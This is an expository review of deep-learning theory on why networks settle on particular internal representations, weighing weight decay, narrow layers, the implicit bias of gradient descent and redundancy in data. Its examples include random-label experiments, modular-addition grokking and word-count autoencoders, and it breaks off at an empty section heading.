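# Explicit and Implicit Pressures on the Representations Neural Networks Learn

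## Why fitting the data does not fix the representation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a word, and computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate values, which often have a recognisable order. In language models, for instance, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain this pattern. The training examples specify only the outputs, and a network can usually produce the right outputs with many different internal arrangements. Why training produces one arrangement rather than another is an open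 question in the theory of deep learning.

### The parts of a training set-up

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and, in most networks, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Its outputs are called activations, and the pattern of activations that encodes an input is the network's *representation* of that input. Networks that take discrete symbols as input begin with a table of learned vectors called *embeddings*, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word) or, if the data describe a graph, one for each node.

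The task is defined by a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For numerical targets, this is often the squared error. For predicting a class or the next token, it is usually cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the correct answer. Training uses some version of *gradient descent*, which starts from an initial setting of the weights, usually random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Engineers often add a *regulariser*, a term or rule that favours some weight settings over others. Weight decay, the one that will matter most here, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

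Modern networks are typically *overparameterised*, which means they have more weights than the training examples can determine. Even ordinary linear regression has no unique least-squares solution when there are more weights than data points, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. The solutions that fit the data perfectly form a flat space whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of data points.

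### One function, many interiors

Weight settings that fit the same dataset can compute different functions, which agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. They can also compute the same function on every possible input and differ only internally.

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only their numbering. If the neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and copy a positive one, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also preserves the output, as does adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The added neuron can respond to the input in any way, since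 nothing downstream depends on it.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden representation of a two-layer linear network can vary while the network's function stays the same. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation of the input x is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel in the product, but the hidden representation becomes QW₁x. Braun et al. compare representations by computing the inner product between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. The resulting similarity matrix captures the geometry of the representation and is unaffected by rotations.

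Across all perfect fits, that matrix can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the task was to place items in a hierarchy, but the hidden vectors for those items trace the shape of an elephant. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits. They then reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images to resemble, together, a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted classes on the training set.

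Networks that compute the same function, and not just predict the same classes, can still have different representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) constructs ReLU networks that compute exactly the same solution to XOR (output one when exactly one of two inputs is on) but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Representations can vary more as networks become more overparameterised, because spare neurons can carry features that cancel out or never reach the output.

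These examples are constructed, and ordinary training might never produce representations like them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that two search procedures did produce. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning a colour, so the behaviour of every hidden neuron can also be displayed as a picture. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. Kumar and colleagues trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and it did so with radically different hidden neurons. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the image, while the trained network split information about a single regularity across disconnected pieces that interfered with one another. The comparison shows that the way a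 network is found can affect its representation, even when the output is the same. However, this is a toy domain, and the two searches differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

### Generalisation is a separate question

Explaining why a network *generalises*, or does well on examples it never saw in training, does not by itself explain why it has the representation it has, though discussions often confuse the two questions. Test performance depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function make the same errors on every test, even if their representations differ.

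Braun and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for linear networks. Even among the perfect fits with the lowest error on a separate, unseen dataset, the hidden representations of the training inputs are almost arbitrary. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not determine them either, but the fits most robust to noise in the weights all share one similarity matrix, which the data determine. This is because noise in the outgoing weights is multiplied by the hidden activations, so unnecessary hidden activity adds error. The fits with the smallest total squared weight also share a single similarity matrix, though in general a different one.

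A network's embeddings may also end up in an orderly arrangement when there is nothing to generalise to, as when it memorises a list of arbitrary facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) therefore add a "memorization puzzle" to the older puzzle about generalisation, which dominated the theory for a long time. Simon and colleagues write that researchers first asked what simple models can express, then when learning from finite samples generalises, and only later had to account for structured internal representations.

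### Three candidate explanations

If many interiors fit equally well, something other than the fit has to break the tie.

An *explicit pressure* is anything written into the set-up that favours some solutions over others. Examples include weight decay, a bottleneck (a layer too narrow to hold every feature of the data separately), and an objective that a network can meet only by learning a particular structure.

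*Statistical redundancy* is regularity in the data that makes some examples predictable from others, so the data can be described more briefly than by listing every example. Ordinary text contains a lot of it. On this explanation, the order in the representation comes from order already in the data.

An *implicit pressure* is a preference among equally good fits that is not written into the objective. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the standard name, implicit regularisation, and attributes the preference to the training algorithm, the initial weights, the model's parameterisation and the path training takes. Zhao also warns that the name does not mean the preferred fit will generalise well, which depends on the data and the architecture.

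These explanations are compatible. Redundancy in the data gives the network structure to learn, but the matrix Q above can scramble the hidden layer however regular the data are. So we also need some pressure, explicit or implicit, to explain the form in which that structure appears.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how explicit and implicit pressures differ. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set is a single example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. A perfect fit requires only that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 3) and every other point on that line fit the example equally well.

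If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2), the error times the input, so gradient descent can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights stay on multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits is (1, 2) itself. This is also the smallest fit, with a squared size of 5 compared with 25 for (5, 0), even though the loss does not penalize size.

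If training starts from (5, 0), the error is already zero, so the gradient is zero too and the weights do not move. Training from (1, 0), which does not fit the data, ends at (1.8, 1.6). *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general formula for linear models, in which training ends at the starting point plus the smallest correction that makes the model fit the data. The implicit pressure therefore pulls the weights towards their starting point, and it favours small weights only because people usually start training near zero.

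Slight weight decay changes this. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) added, the loss has exactly one minimum, at 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). For λ = 0.01 that is about (0.998, 1.996), and training reaches it from both (0, 0) and (5, 0). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that, for small λ, gradient descent ends within a distance proportional to λ of the smallest-norm fit, wherever it starts.

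The weights move away from (5, 0) slowly, though. (5, 0) is the sum of (1, 2) and (4, −2). The part (4, −2) contributes nothing to the output on the training example, so only weight decay acts on it, and with λ = 0.01 it takes about 69 units of training time to halve, whereas an error in the fit halves in about 0.14. If the run stopped soon after the loss levelled off, weight decay would seem to have done nothing.

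Hastie and colleagues and Zhao both note that in linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the fit with the smallest weight norm, which is also the limit of a vanishing penalty. Finding a network at this fit therefore does not show which kind of pressure put it there, though changing the starting point can.

The implicit pressure also depends on how the model is parameterized. Zhao works through the same example with a target of 1 instead of 5, and considers training two parameters whose squares serve as the weights. Scaled up to a target of 5, gradient descent from tiny, equal starting values ends near (0, 2.5). This is the non-negative fit with the smallest sum, whereas the original model found the fit with the smallest sum of squares. A weight that is the square of a parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weight with the stronger early push grows much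 faster than the other.

The fits (1, 2) and (5, 0) are different functions. They give 1 and 5 on a new input (1, 0), and which is right is a question of generalisation. A question of representation arises with even one hidden neuron. If the neuron has incoming weights v and outgoing weight a, the output is a(v·x). Then v = (1, 2) with a = 1 and v = (10, 20) with a = 0.1 compute the same function, but their hidden activations on the training example are 5 and 50. Gradient descent changes neither solution. Slight weight decay moves both towards the fit with the smallest total squared weight, roughly v = (0.67, 1.34) and a = 1.50, where the activation is about 3.3.

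### Who holds what

Nobody can draw the line of perfect fits for a real network, and researchers disagree about which pressure determines the representation it learns. Some argue that regularisers cannot explain what networks learn, because networks train well without them and can still fit random labels with them. Many accounts of word and graph embeddings nevertheless attribute their structure to a bottleneck or a regulariser. Karkada and colleagues attribute it to symmetries in how often words occur together in the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report orderly embeddings, which they call geometric memory, even where the facts contain no redundancy and the usual explicit pressures are absent. They trace these embeddings to a bias that arises under cross-entropy in a simple two-layer model, and leave the cause in deeper networks open. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026)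 supports the view that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can store facts in structured embeddings. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) argue that perfect memorisation alone does not produce such structure, which appears only when the task and the shape of the graph together rule out enough of the alternatives. The main disagreements are whether memorising alone produces structure, and whether the implicit pressure comes from the training dynamics (the path the weights take from their starting point) or from the architecture and the loss.

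## The argument from networks trained without regularisers

The argument that regularisers cannot explain what networks learn began as an argument about test error. Classical learning theory rests on the *capacity* of a class of models, meaning how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, draw two recipes from it. An engineer can choose a low-capacity class, which guarantees that error on new data will probably be close to error on the training data, or keep a high-capacity class and add a regulariser that gives up some fit for simplicity. A large network trained without regularisers follows neither recipe. The theory does not prove that such a network must fail, but researchers usually expected it to overfit, meaning that it would fit accidents of its training set and do badly on new data.

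### Wider networks, lower test error

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, tested that expectation by making networks wider. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and no regulariser.

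On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden neurons reached zero training error with only 3,520 weights for 50,000 images. As more neurons were added, the test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. On the classical view it should have risen, because the extra neurons added capacity but could not improve the fit to the training set.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks did better only because they could express a better rule. They trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden neurons for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and relabelled every image with its predictions. A network of that size could then reproduce every label, yet test error still fell as they widened the networks further. Randomising five per cent of the labels caused no significant overfitting either. Weight decay, tuned on separate data, lowered the test error slightly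 but did not change the trend.

They tentatively suggested that the optimiser leads towards fits of low complexity, perhaps those with small weights. The random batches did not seem to matter, since conjugate gradient descent on the full training set gave almost identical results.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) adapted a randomisation test from statistics. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network with the same architecture, optimiser and settings as before. They expected training to stall or slow down badly, since the labels were now unrelated to the images.

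A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the image), reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give with ten classes. The networks could also fit images with scrambled pixels and images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 learned 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

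Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any values assigned to n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line on which no two coincide. It then adds n hidden neurons that each take an example's position on this line as input. The first neuron switches on just before the first example, the second between the first and second examples, and so on, so that the kth example activates exactly k neurons. The output weights are then set one at a time. The first weight makes the output correct for the first example, and each later weight corrects the output for the next example without changing the earlier ones.

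This is a lookup table. The hidden layer depends only on the inputs, so the same one works for true and random labels. It encodes only the inputs' order along an arbitrary line.

The random-label result rules out a family of explanations for generalisation. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well a class of models can match random labels on a given set of inputs. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so a bound based on it is too loose to guarantee generalisation. Uniform stability, which measures how far replacing one training example can change the result, also ignores the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that generalises from the one that does not. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that the result rules out only complexity measures that depend solely on the class of functions and on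 properties of the learning algorithm that are independent of the data.

### Regularisers on and off

Zhang and colleagues then returned to the true labels and trained networks with and without regularisers. They tested weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, here random crops) and, on ImageNet only, dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, were as follows.

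| Network | Regularisers tested | Test accuracy with them | Test accuracy without | Training accuracy on random labels, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | crops, weight decay | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | weight decay | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet | crops, weight decay | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | weight decay | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
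| Fully connected, one hidden layer | weight decay | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

AlexNet is another convolutional network, and batch normalisation rescales activations within each batch. The crops account for most of the difference in the two rows that include them. In the seven pairs of runs that differ only in weight decay, adding it changed test accuracy by −0.26 to +1.56 percentage points.

Inception V3 put the right label first for 77.84% of ImageNet test images with all three regularisers, 72.95% with data augmentation alone, 67.18% with weight decay alone and 59.80% with none. Random guessing would give 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

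### The argument, step by step

Together the two papers suggest an argument of this form:

1. The network can fit its training set with a lookup table, because it can fit random labels.
2. A lookup table would fail on new data, but the network does well on new data, and removing the regularisers changes its test accuracy little.
3. So something other than the regularisers selects the solution.
4. The optimiser picks out one fit among many, so a preference of the optimiser is a candidate.

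Networks undoubtedly have the capacity for a lookup table, but it is less clear that training on the true labels could ever have produced one. With random labels, the optimiser can only fit the data by memorising it. True labels contain a pattern it can learn instead, so training on them may be unable to reach a lookup table, even though training on random labels does.

"Little" describes the CIFAR-10 results fairly but understates the effect on ImageNet, where removing all the regularisers raised the error from about 22% to 40%, and weight decay alone recovered more than seven points. Even without regularisers, the network reached 59.80% accuracy, nearly six hundred times the rate of guessing. A network can therefore generalise without regularisers, but this does not mean that regularisers contribute nothing when they are present.

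Removing a regulariser may change nothing even if the regulariser could produce the same solution by itself, because another cause may also be sufficient. In the model with two weights, slight weight decay made almost no difference to a run from (0, 0) but decided the outcome of one from (5, 0). An experiment that switches a regulariser off from the usual starting point tests only whether it is needed there, and a regulariser that isn't needed there may still be sufficient from another starting point.

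The argument's weakest step is attributing generalisation to the optimiser. The architecture, the loss, the initial weights and the data also remain when the regularisers are removed, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the architecture matters. Zhang and colleagues trained the small AlexNet and the fully connected networks with the same optimiser and initial learning rate. Without regularisers, AlexNet reached 76.07% test accuracy and the network with three hidden layers reached 52.39%, although AlexNet has fewer weights. This gap of almost 24 points is several times larger than the effect of any regulariser in the table. The data matter at least as much, since replacing the true labels with random ones reduced the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78% with everything else held fixed.

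Zhang and colleagues did not claim to show that SGD is responsible for good generalisation, though later papers sometimes credit them with it. Their evidence came from linear models, where SGD started from zero reaches the fit with the smallest norm. They solved for that fit directly, using comparisons between pairs of images, and got a test error of 1.2% on MNIST with no regulariser. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. If small weights were the reason for good generalisation, the norm should have fallen. The comparison is loose because the two norms belong to different encodings of the images, but Zhang and colleagues also called the minimum norm "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

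### Real data and noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) accepted that networks can memorise noise and asked whether they learn real data the same way. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with true labels, with random labels, and with random noise in place of the images.

If a network only stored its examples, no example should be much harder than another. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time from a random start and for one pass over the data, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples consistently right or consistently wrong, as one would expect if some follow a common pattern and others do not. With noise images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce.

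Adding training examples also lengthened training much more on noise than on real data. Arpit and colleagues reason that when inputs and labels are meaningfully related, each new example gives further, "possibly redundant", evidence of the same rule, whereas each noise image has to be memorised separately.

The order of learning gives the most direct evidence. When part of the training set had random labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Over the same period, a growing share of images lay so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change in the pixels could flip the predicted class. The network therefore learned shared patterns first and the exceptions later, with a more complicated function.

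Arpit and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for every setting of six regularisers, including dropout, weight decay and added noise. With suitable settings, a regulariser could greatly reduce memorisation of random labels without lowering the network's best accuracy on real images. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it.

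The claim that regularisers are insufficient needs qualifying. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, but a regulariser's effect depends on its strength, and Zhang and colleagues did not search for settings that would block memorisation. They also report that their AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. The claim that regularisers are unnecessary still holds, because it rests on the runs without them.

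Arpit and colleagues conclude that how much a network memorises depends on the data as well as on the architecture and the training procedure. They leave open why networks find fits that generalise. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues observed networks learning simple patterns first but did not rigorously explain why. The observation is consistent with an implicit preference of gradient descent, but such a preference could only be seen because the images contained patterns to learn.

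### Readings from 2025 and 2026

The common reading is still that generalisation depends mainly on training. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) takes the random-label experiments to suggest that generalisation depends less on how much a network can represent than on biases introduced by training. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a blog essay written ten years after the experiments, is more cautious and lists both the architecture and the optimiser as possible sources of the bias.

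Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that the results require us to rethink generalisation. Wilson argues that simple linear models reproduce them, and that they can all be explained by a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions without excluding the others. A model flexible enough to fit noise can still prefer a simple fit whenever the data allow one. If linear models behave the same way, then fitting random labels and generalising on true ones is not evidence of a mechanism peculiar to deep networks.

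Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some preference must break the tie, but they object to treating it as an explanation. They distinguish regularisation, which sacrifices fit for simplicity, from an inductive bias that chooses among perfect fits. The classical guarantees cannot cover a perfect fit to noisy data. Suppose even the best possible rule would get 10% of new examples wrong because their labels are partly random. A network with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and test error, however much data it was trained on, so no theorem can guarantee a small gap.

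The newer accounts therefore explain generalisation by the simplicity of the individual fit, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties this kind of simplicity to good generalisation as classical theory does for low capacity. Whether a fit counts as simple also depends on how one writes the model down. A small norm helps only if the world, or the way people collect datasets, happens to favour functions with a small norm in that form. The claim that SGD tends to find simple fits and that simple fits generalise therefore rests on an assumption about the data.

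Simon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They think an implicit bias towards simple functions is probably part of the explanation, but expect a full one to depend on particular properties of deep learning and natural data, and to require close study of training itself. The data play a much larger role in both papers' explanations than in the original elimination argument.

### From accuracy to representations

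Neyshabur, Zhang and their colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on the function a network computes. Their results therefore don't rule out a regulariser that hardly affects accuracy but determines the representation. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, for instance, weight decay could select one hidden geometry without changing any prediction.

Conversely, a representation might keep its structure after every regulariser is removed. Testing this requires repeating the comparison and looking inside the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does part of this by repeating the random-label test on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a network that reads sequences one step at a time), and tracking the weight matrices during training. With true labels, the inner layers had low rank (their content lay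 in few independent directions), but their rank was much higher with random labels. The inner layers also became aligned under true labels, even without weight decay, whereas under random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished with more training.

So at least one kind of internal order can arise without weight decay. That order lasted only when the labels followed a pattern, so structure in the data could explain it just as well as the optimiser could. The finding also concerns weight matrices, and a low-rank layer limits how many directions a representation can use but doesn't determine how the inputs are arranged along them.

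Redundancy is the other obstacle. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, so what a network learns from some pictures of cats helps it with the rest. Random labels remove the link between image and label, but the images still share edges, textures and colours. Arpit and colleagues found signs that networks use these shared features even when the labels are random, both in the filters of the first layer and in the uneven difficulty of the examples. Replacing the images with independent noise and randomising the labels would remove this regularity too. Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks could fit noise images, but did not examine the hidden layers for structure. Noroozizadeh and colleagues later looked for such structure in networks trained on facts that contain no redundancy.

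## The case for explicit pressures: weight decay and narrow layers

Weight decay can determine how many directions a hidden layer uses, even where it barely changes accuracy. A network multiplies its layers together, so penalizing the squared size of each layer amounts to a different penalty on their product, one that can remove weak directions altogether. A narrow layer removes directions more directly, by capping how many can pass through it.

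### How weight decay removes a direction

In the simplest case, two numbers u and v multiply to give a product w, and the penalty is half the sum of their squares. Many pairs have the product 6. The penalty is 18.5 for (6, 1), 6.5 for (3, 2) and 6 for (√6, √6). No pair with this product has a smaller penalty, because (u − v)² is never negative, so (u² + v²)/2 is at least uv. For any w, the penalty is smallest when the factors are equal in size, and it then equals |w|.

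For matrices, the *singular values* take the place of |w|. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are those amounts. Their sum is the *nuclear norm*. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) prove in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that, over all ways to write a matrix W as a product UVᵀ, the minimum of half the sum of the squared entries of U and V is the nuclear norm of W. Giving each factor the square root of every singular value achieves this minimum, and an inequality like the one for u and v rules out anything lower. Weight decay of strength λ on both factors is therefore equivalent to a penalty of λ times the nuclear norm of their product.

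Suppose the target matrix has singular values 4 and 1, the loss is half the squared error, and λ is 1.5. Each direction then poses its own small problem. For the first, the best value s minimises ½(s − 4)² + 1.5s, which gives s = 2.5. For the second, raising s above zero reduces the error term at a rate of at most 1 and raises the penalty at a rate of 1.5, so the best value is 0. Weight decay has removed that direction. Other limits on the same target give different results:

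| Limit on the product | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Weight decay of 1.5 on two factors | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weight decay of 1.5 on a single matrix | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Hidden layer of width one | 4 | 0 |

With a single matrix, weight decay shrinks both values by the same proportion, but never to zero. The narrow layer drops the weaker direction and keeps the stronger one at full size.

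In a two-layer linear network, the factors with the smallest total squared weight stretch the hidden representation by √2.5, or about 1.58, along the first direction and flatten it along the second. These factors are determined except for a rotation of the hidden layer, which is consistent with Braun and colleagues' proof that all fits minimising this total share one similarity matrix. Flattening a weak direction may hardly change accuracy, because that direction may seldom affect which class gets the highest score. The identity is exact for a product of two matrices under plain gradient descent. It is only a guide for networks with ReLUs, or for optimisers such as AdamW that apply the decay separately from the gradient.

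### A circle in place of a simplex

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to P − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by P. With P = 97, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. The numbers are presented as unrelated symbols, and training uses only some of the possible pairs. Networks often fit those pairs early, fail on the rest for thousands of steps, and then abruptly improve on them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

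Tan and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97 and found that its embeddings lay on a circle. The output weights for the 97 answers also lay on a circle, with neighbouring answers less than four degrees apart. Theories of classification suggest a different arrangement, in which K classes form a *simplex* in K − 1 dimensions, all equally far from one another. Four classes would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and 97 would need 96 dimensions.

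To explain the circle, Tan and colleagues compare the cross-entropy and nuclear norm of the two arrangements, using output vectors of length one. The simplex has the lower cross-entropy, but only by about 0.236, and this gap stays nearly constant as the number of classes grows. The circle has the lower nuclear norm. All its squared size is in two directions, with singular values of about 6.96 each, which sum to 13.93. The simplex spreads the same squared size over 96 directions, with singular values just above 1, which sum to 96.50. A penalty on the squared size of the output matrix alone would be the same for both arrangements, but weight decay on two factors penalizes the circle less.

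The circle has the lower total loss once λ times the difference in nuclear norm, 82.57, exceeds the loss gap of 0.236. The critical weight decay is therefore about 0.0029. It is of order 1/K, because the difference in nuclear norm grows roughly in proportion to K while the loss gap does not. For 970 classes, the same formula gives about 0.00026.

The scaling with K is more informative than the number. With vectors of length one, both arrangements give the correct answer a probability below 3%, far below the confidence of a trained network. If the *logits* (the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities) were ten times larger, the cross-entropy would be about 2.52 for the circle and 0.004 for the simplex, and the critical decay would rise to about 0.03. The calculation also compares two finished arrangements, so it does not show that training reaches the one with the lower total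 loss.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs with different amounts of weight decay, giving a tenth of the training examples random labels. With no decay, the network fitted every training label, including the random ones, and got none of the test pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, it reached almost 100% accuracy on the correct labels, the random labels and the test pairs. At 0.0005 it still generalised but no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to converge.

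Most hidden neurons shrank towards zero in these experiments. The few that grew each had weights close to a wave of a single frequency around the cycle of numbers. Wang and colleagues explain this as a contest much like the one between u and v. A frequency in one set of a neuron's weights grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two sets, while decay shrinks all three. The random initial weights determine which frequencies grow fast enough to survive. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in a network trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. Each neuron's dominant frequency keeps growing while decay prunes the others. In that account, decay refines features that had already begun to form.

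Weight decay helps confine the circle to two dimensions, but it cannot alone explain why the numbers appear in a regular order around it. Tan and colleagues argue that the output weights settle into a plane first, and the gradients that reach the embeddings then lie in a matching plane. Decay removes whatever lies outside that plane, just as it removed the part (4, −2) in the model with two weights. Within the plane, the labels fix the order, because the angles for two numbers must combine to give the angle for their sum.

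### Word counts through a narrow layer

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied explicit pressures by training an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a hidden layer and then reconstructs it, on text. The training data came from about 1.6 million passages in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The same matrix encoded and decoded the words, so each word had one learned vector, and a ReLU followed the decoder.

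When two word vectors are not perpendicular, the presence of one word affects the reconstruction of the other. The network can keep these effects small and remove them with a negative offset and the ReLU. Alternatively, it can give similar vectors to words that occur together, so that the presence of one helps reconstruct the other. In the trained autoencoders, for example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

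The arrangement that cuts off the leaks needs a vector of roughly unit length for every word, for a total squared size near 10,000. The arrangement that projects the data onto its 200 strongest directions needs a total of only 200, but loses the variation outside them. Because the encoder and decoder share one matrix, the squared size of that matrix equals the nuclear norm of the linear map from input to reconstruction, before the ReLU. Weight decay therefore favours the second arrangement, in which related words share directions.

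The trained autoencoders fit this account. With a hidden layer of 200, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened as the layer widened to 800 and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a broader comparison, clusters appeared over a larger range of widths with weight decay set to 4 than with it set to 0. The evidence is visual, though, consisting of two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

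Prieto and colleagues show that the vectors for the twelve months also formed a circle at width 1,000. The correlations between months in the text already trace a circle, so the shape comes from the data, as derivations from corpus statistics explain in more detail. But as the hidden layer widened, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and lost their circle, while the vectors for Roman numerals stayed in order. The comparison with and without weight decay was for the clusters, so it does not establish the same effect for the months.

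A smaller experiment separates the effect of width from that of the data more cleanly. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on twelve artificial "months" with cyclic correlations, keeping the data and the loss the same. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, a ReLU autoencoder arranged the feature vectors in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, so that each feature's interference with its partner was negative and the ReLU set it to zero. With twelve, every feature could have its own direction, and the structure disappeared. The width of the layer therefore determined which structure appeared.

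An objective can also impose structure without a narrow layer or correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass directions, using pairs drawn from 1,000 cities. No two cities occurred together more than once, yet a linear readout of the embeddings explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities held out when fitting the readout. Keeping only the embedding directions that carried the coordinates reduced accuracy from 97.94% to 93.16%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22.43%. The network needed something like a map to compute the answers because they depend on geography.

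### How many features share directions

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their vectors must overlap, which is called *superposition*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how much superposition occurred. They trained autoencoders with 10 to 100 hidden dimensions on 1,000 artificial features, with each feature's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. After training, the vectors had lengths near either zero or one, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5.

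With strong decay, the autoencoder represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and dropped the rest. With weak or negative decay, it represented nearly all 1,000, with overlapping vectors. The effect persisted when Liu and colleagues changed how steeply the feature frequencies fell. The degree of superposition also changed how performance improved with size. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies.

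With negative decay, the rule pulls every feature's vector towards length one rather than simply enlarging the weights. This comes close to requiring the network to represent every feature, so the positive settings are a better test of ordinary weight decay.

Weight decay can produce more sharing of directions or less, depending on how much redundancy the data contains. In the word-count experiments, it encouraged related words to share directions because words occur together in regular patterns, so a few shared directions can reconstruct many of them. Liu and colleagues' artificial features had no such patterns, and dropping the rare ones was the most efficient way to reduce the weights.

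Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in the output vectors of four families of open language models, although none of these models was trained with negative weight decay. They suggest that cross-entropy may be responsible, since it can favour a nonzero vector even for a rare token. Weight decay can tune the number of overlapping features in the toy model, but it may not determine that number in a language model.

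### Similar structure with weight decay at zero

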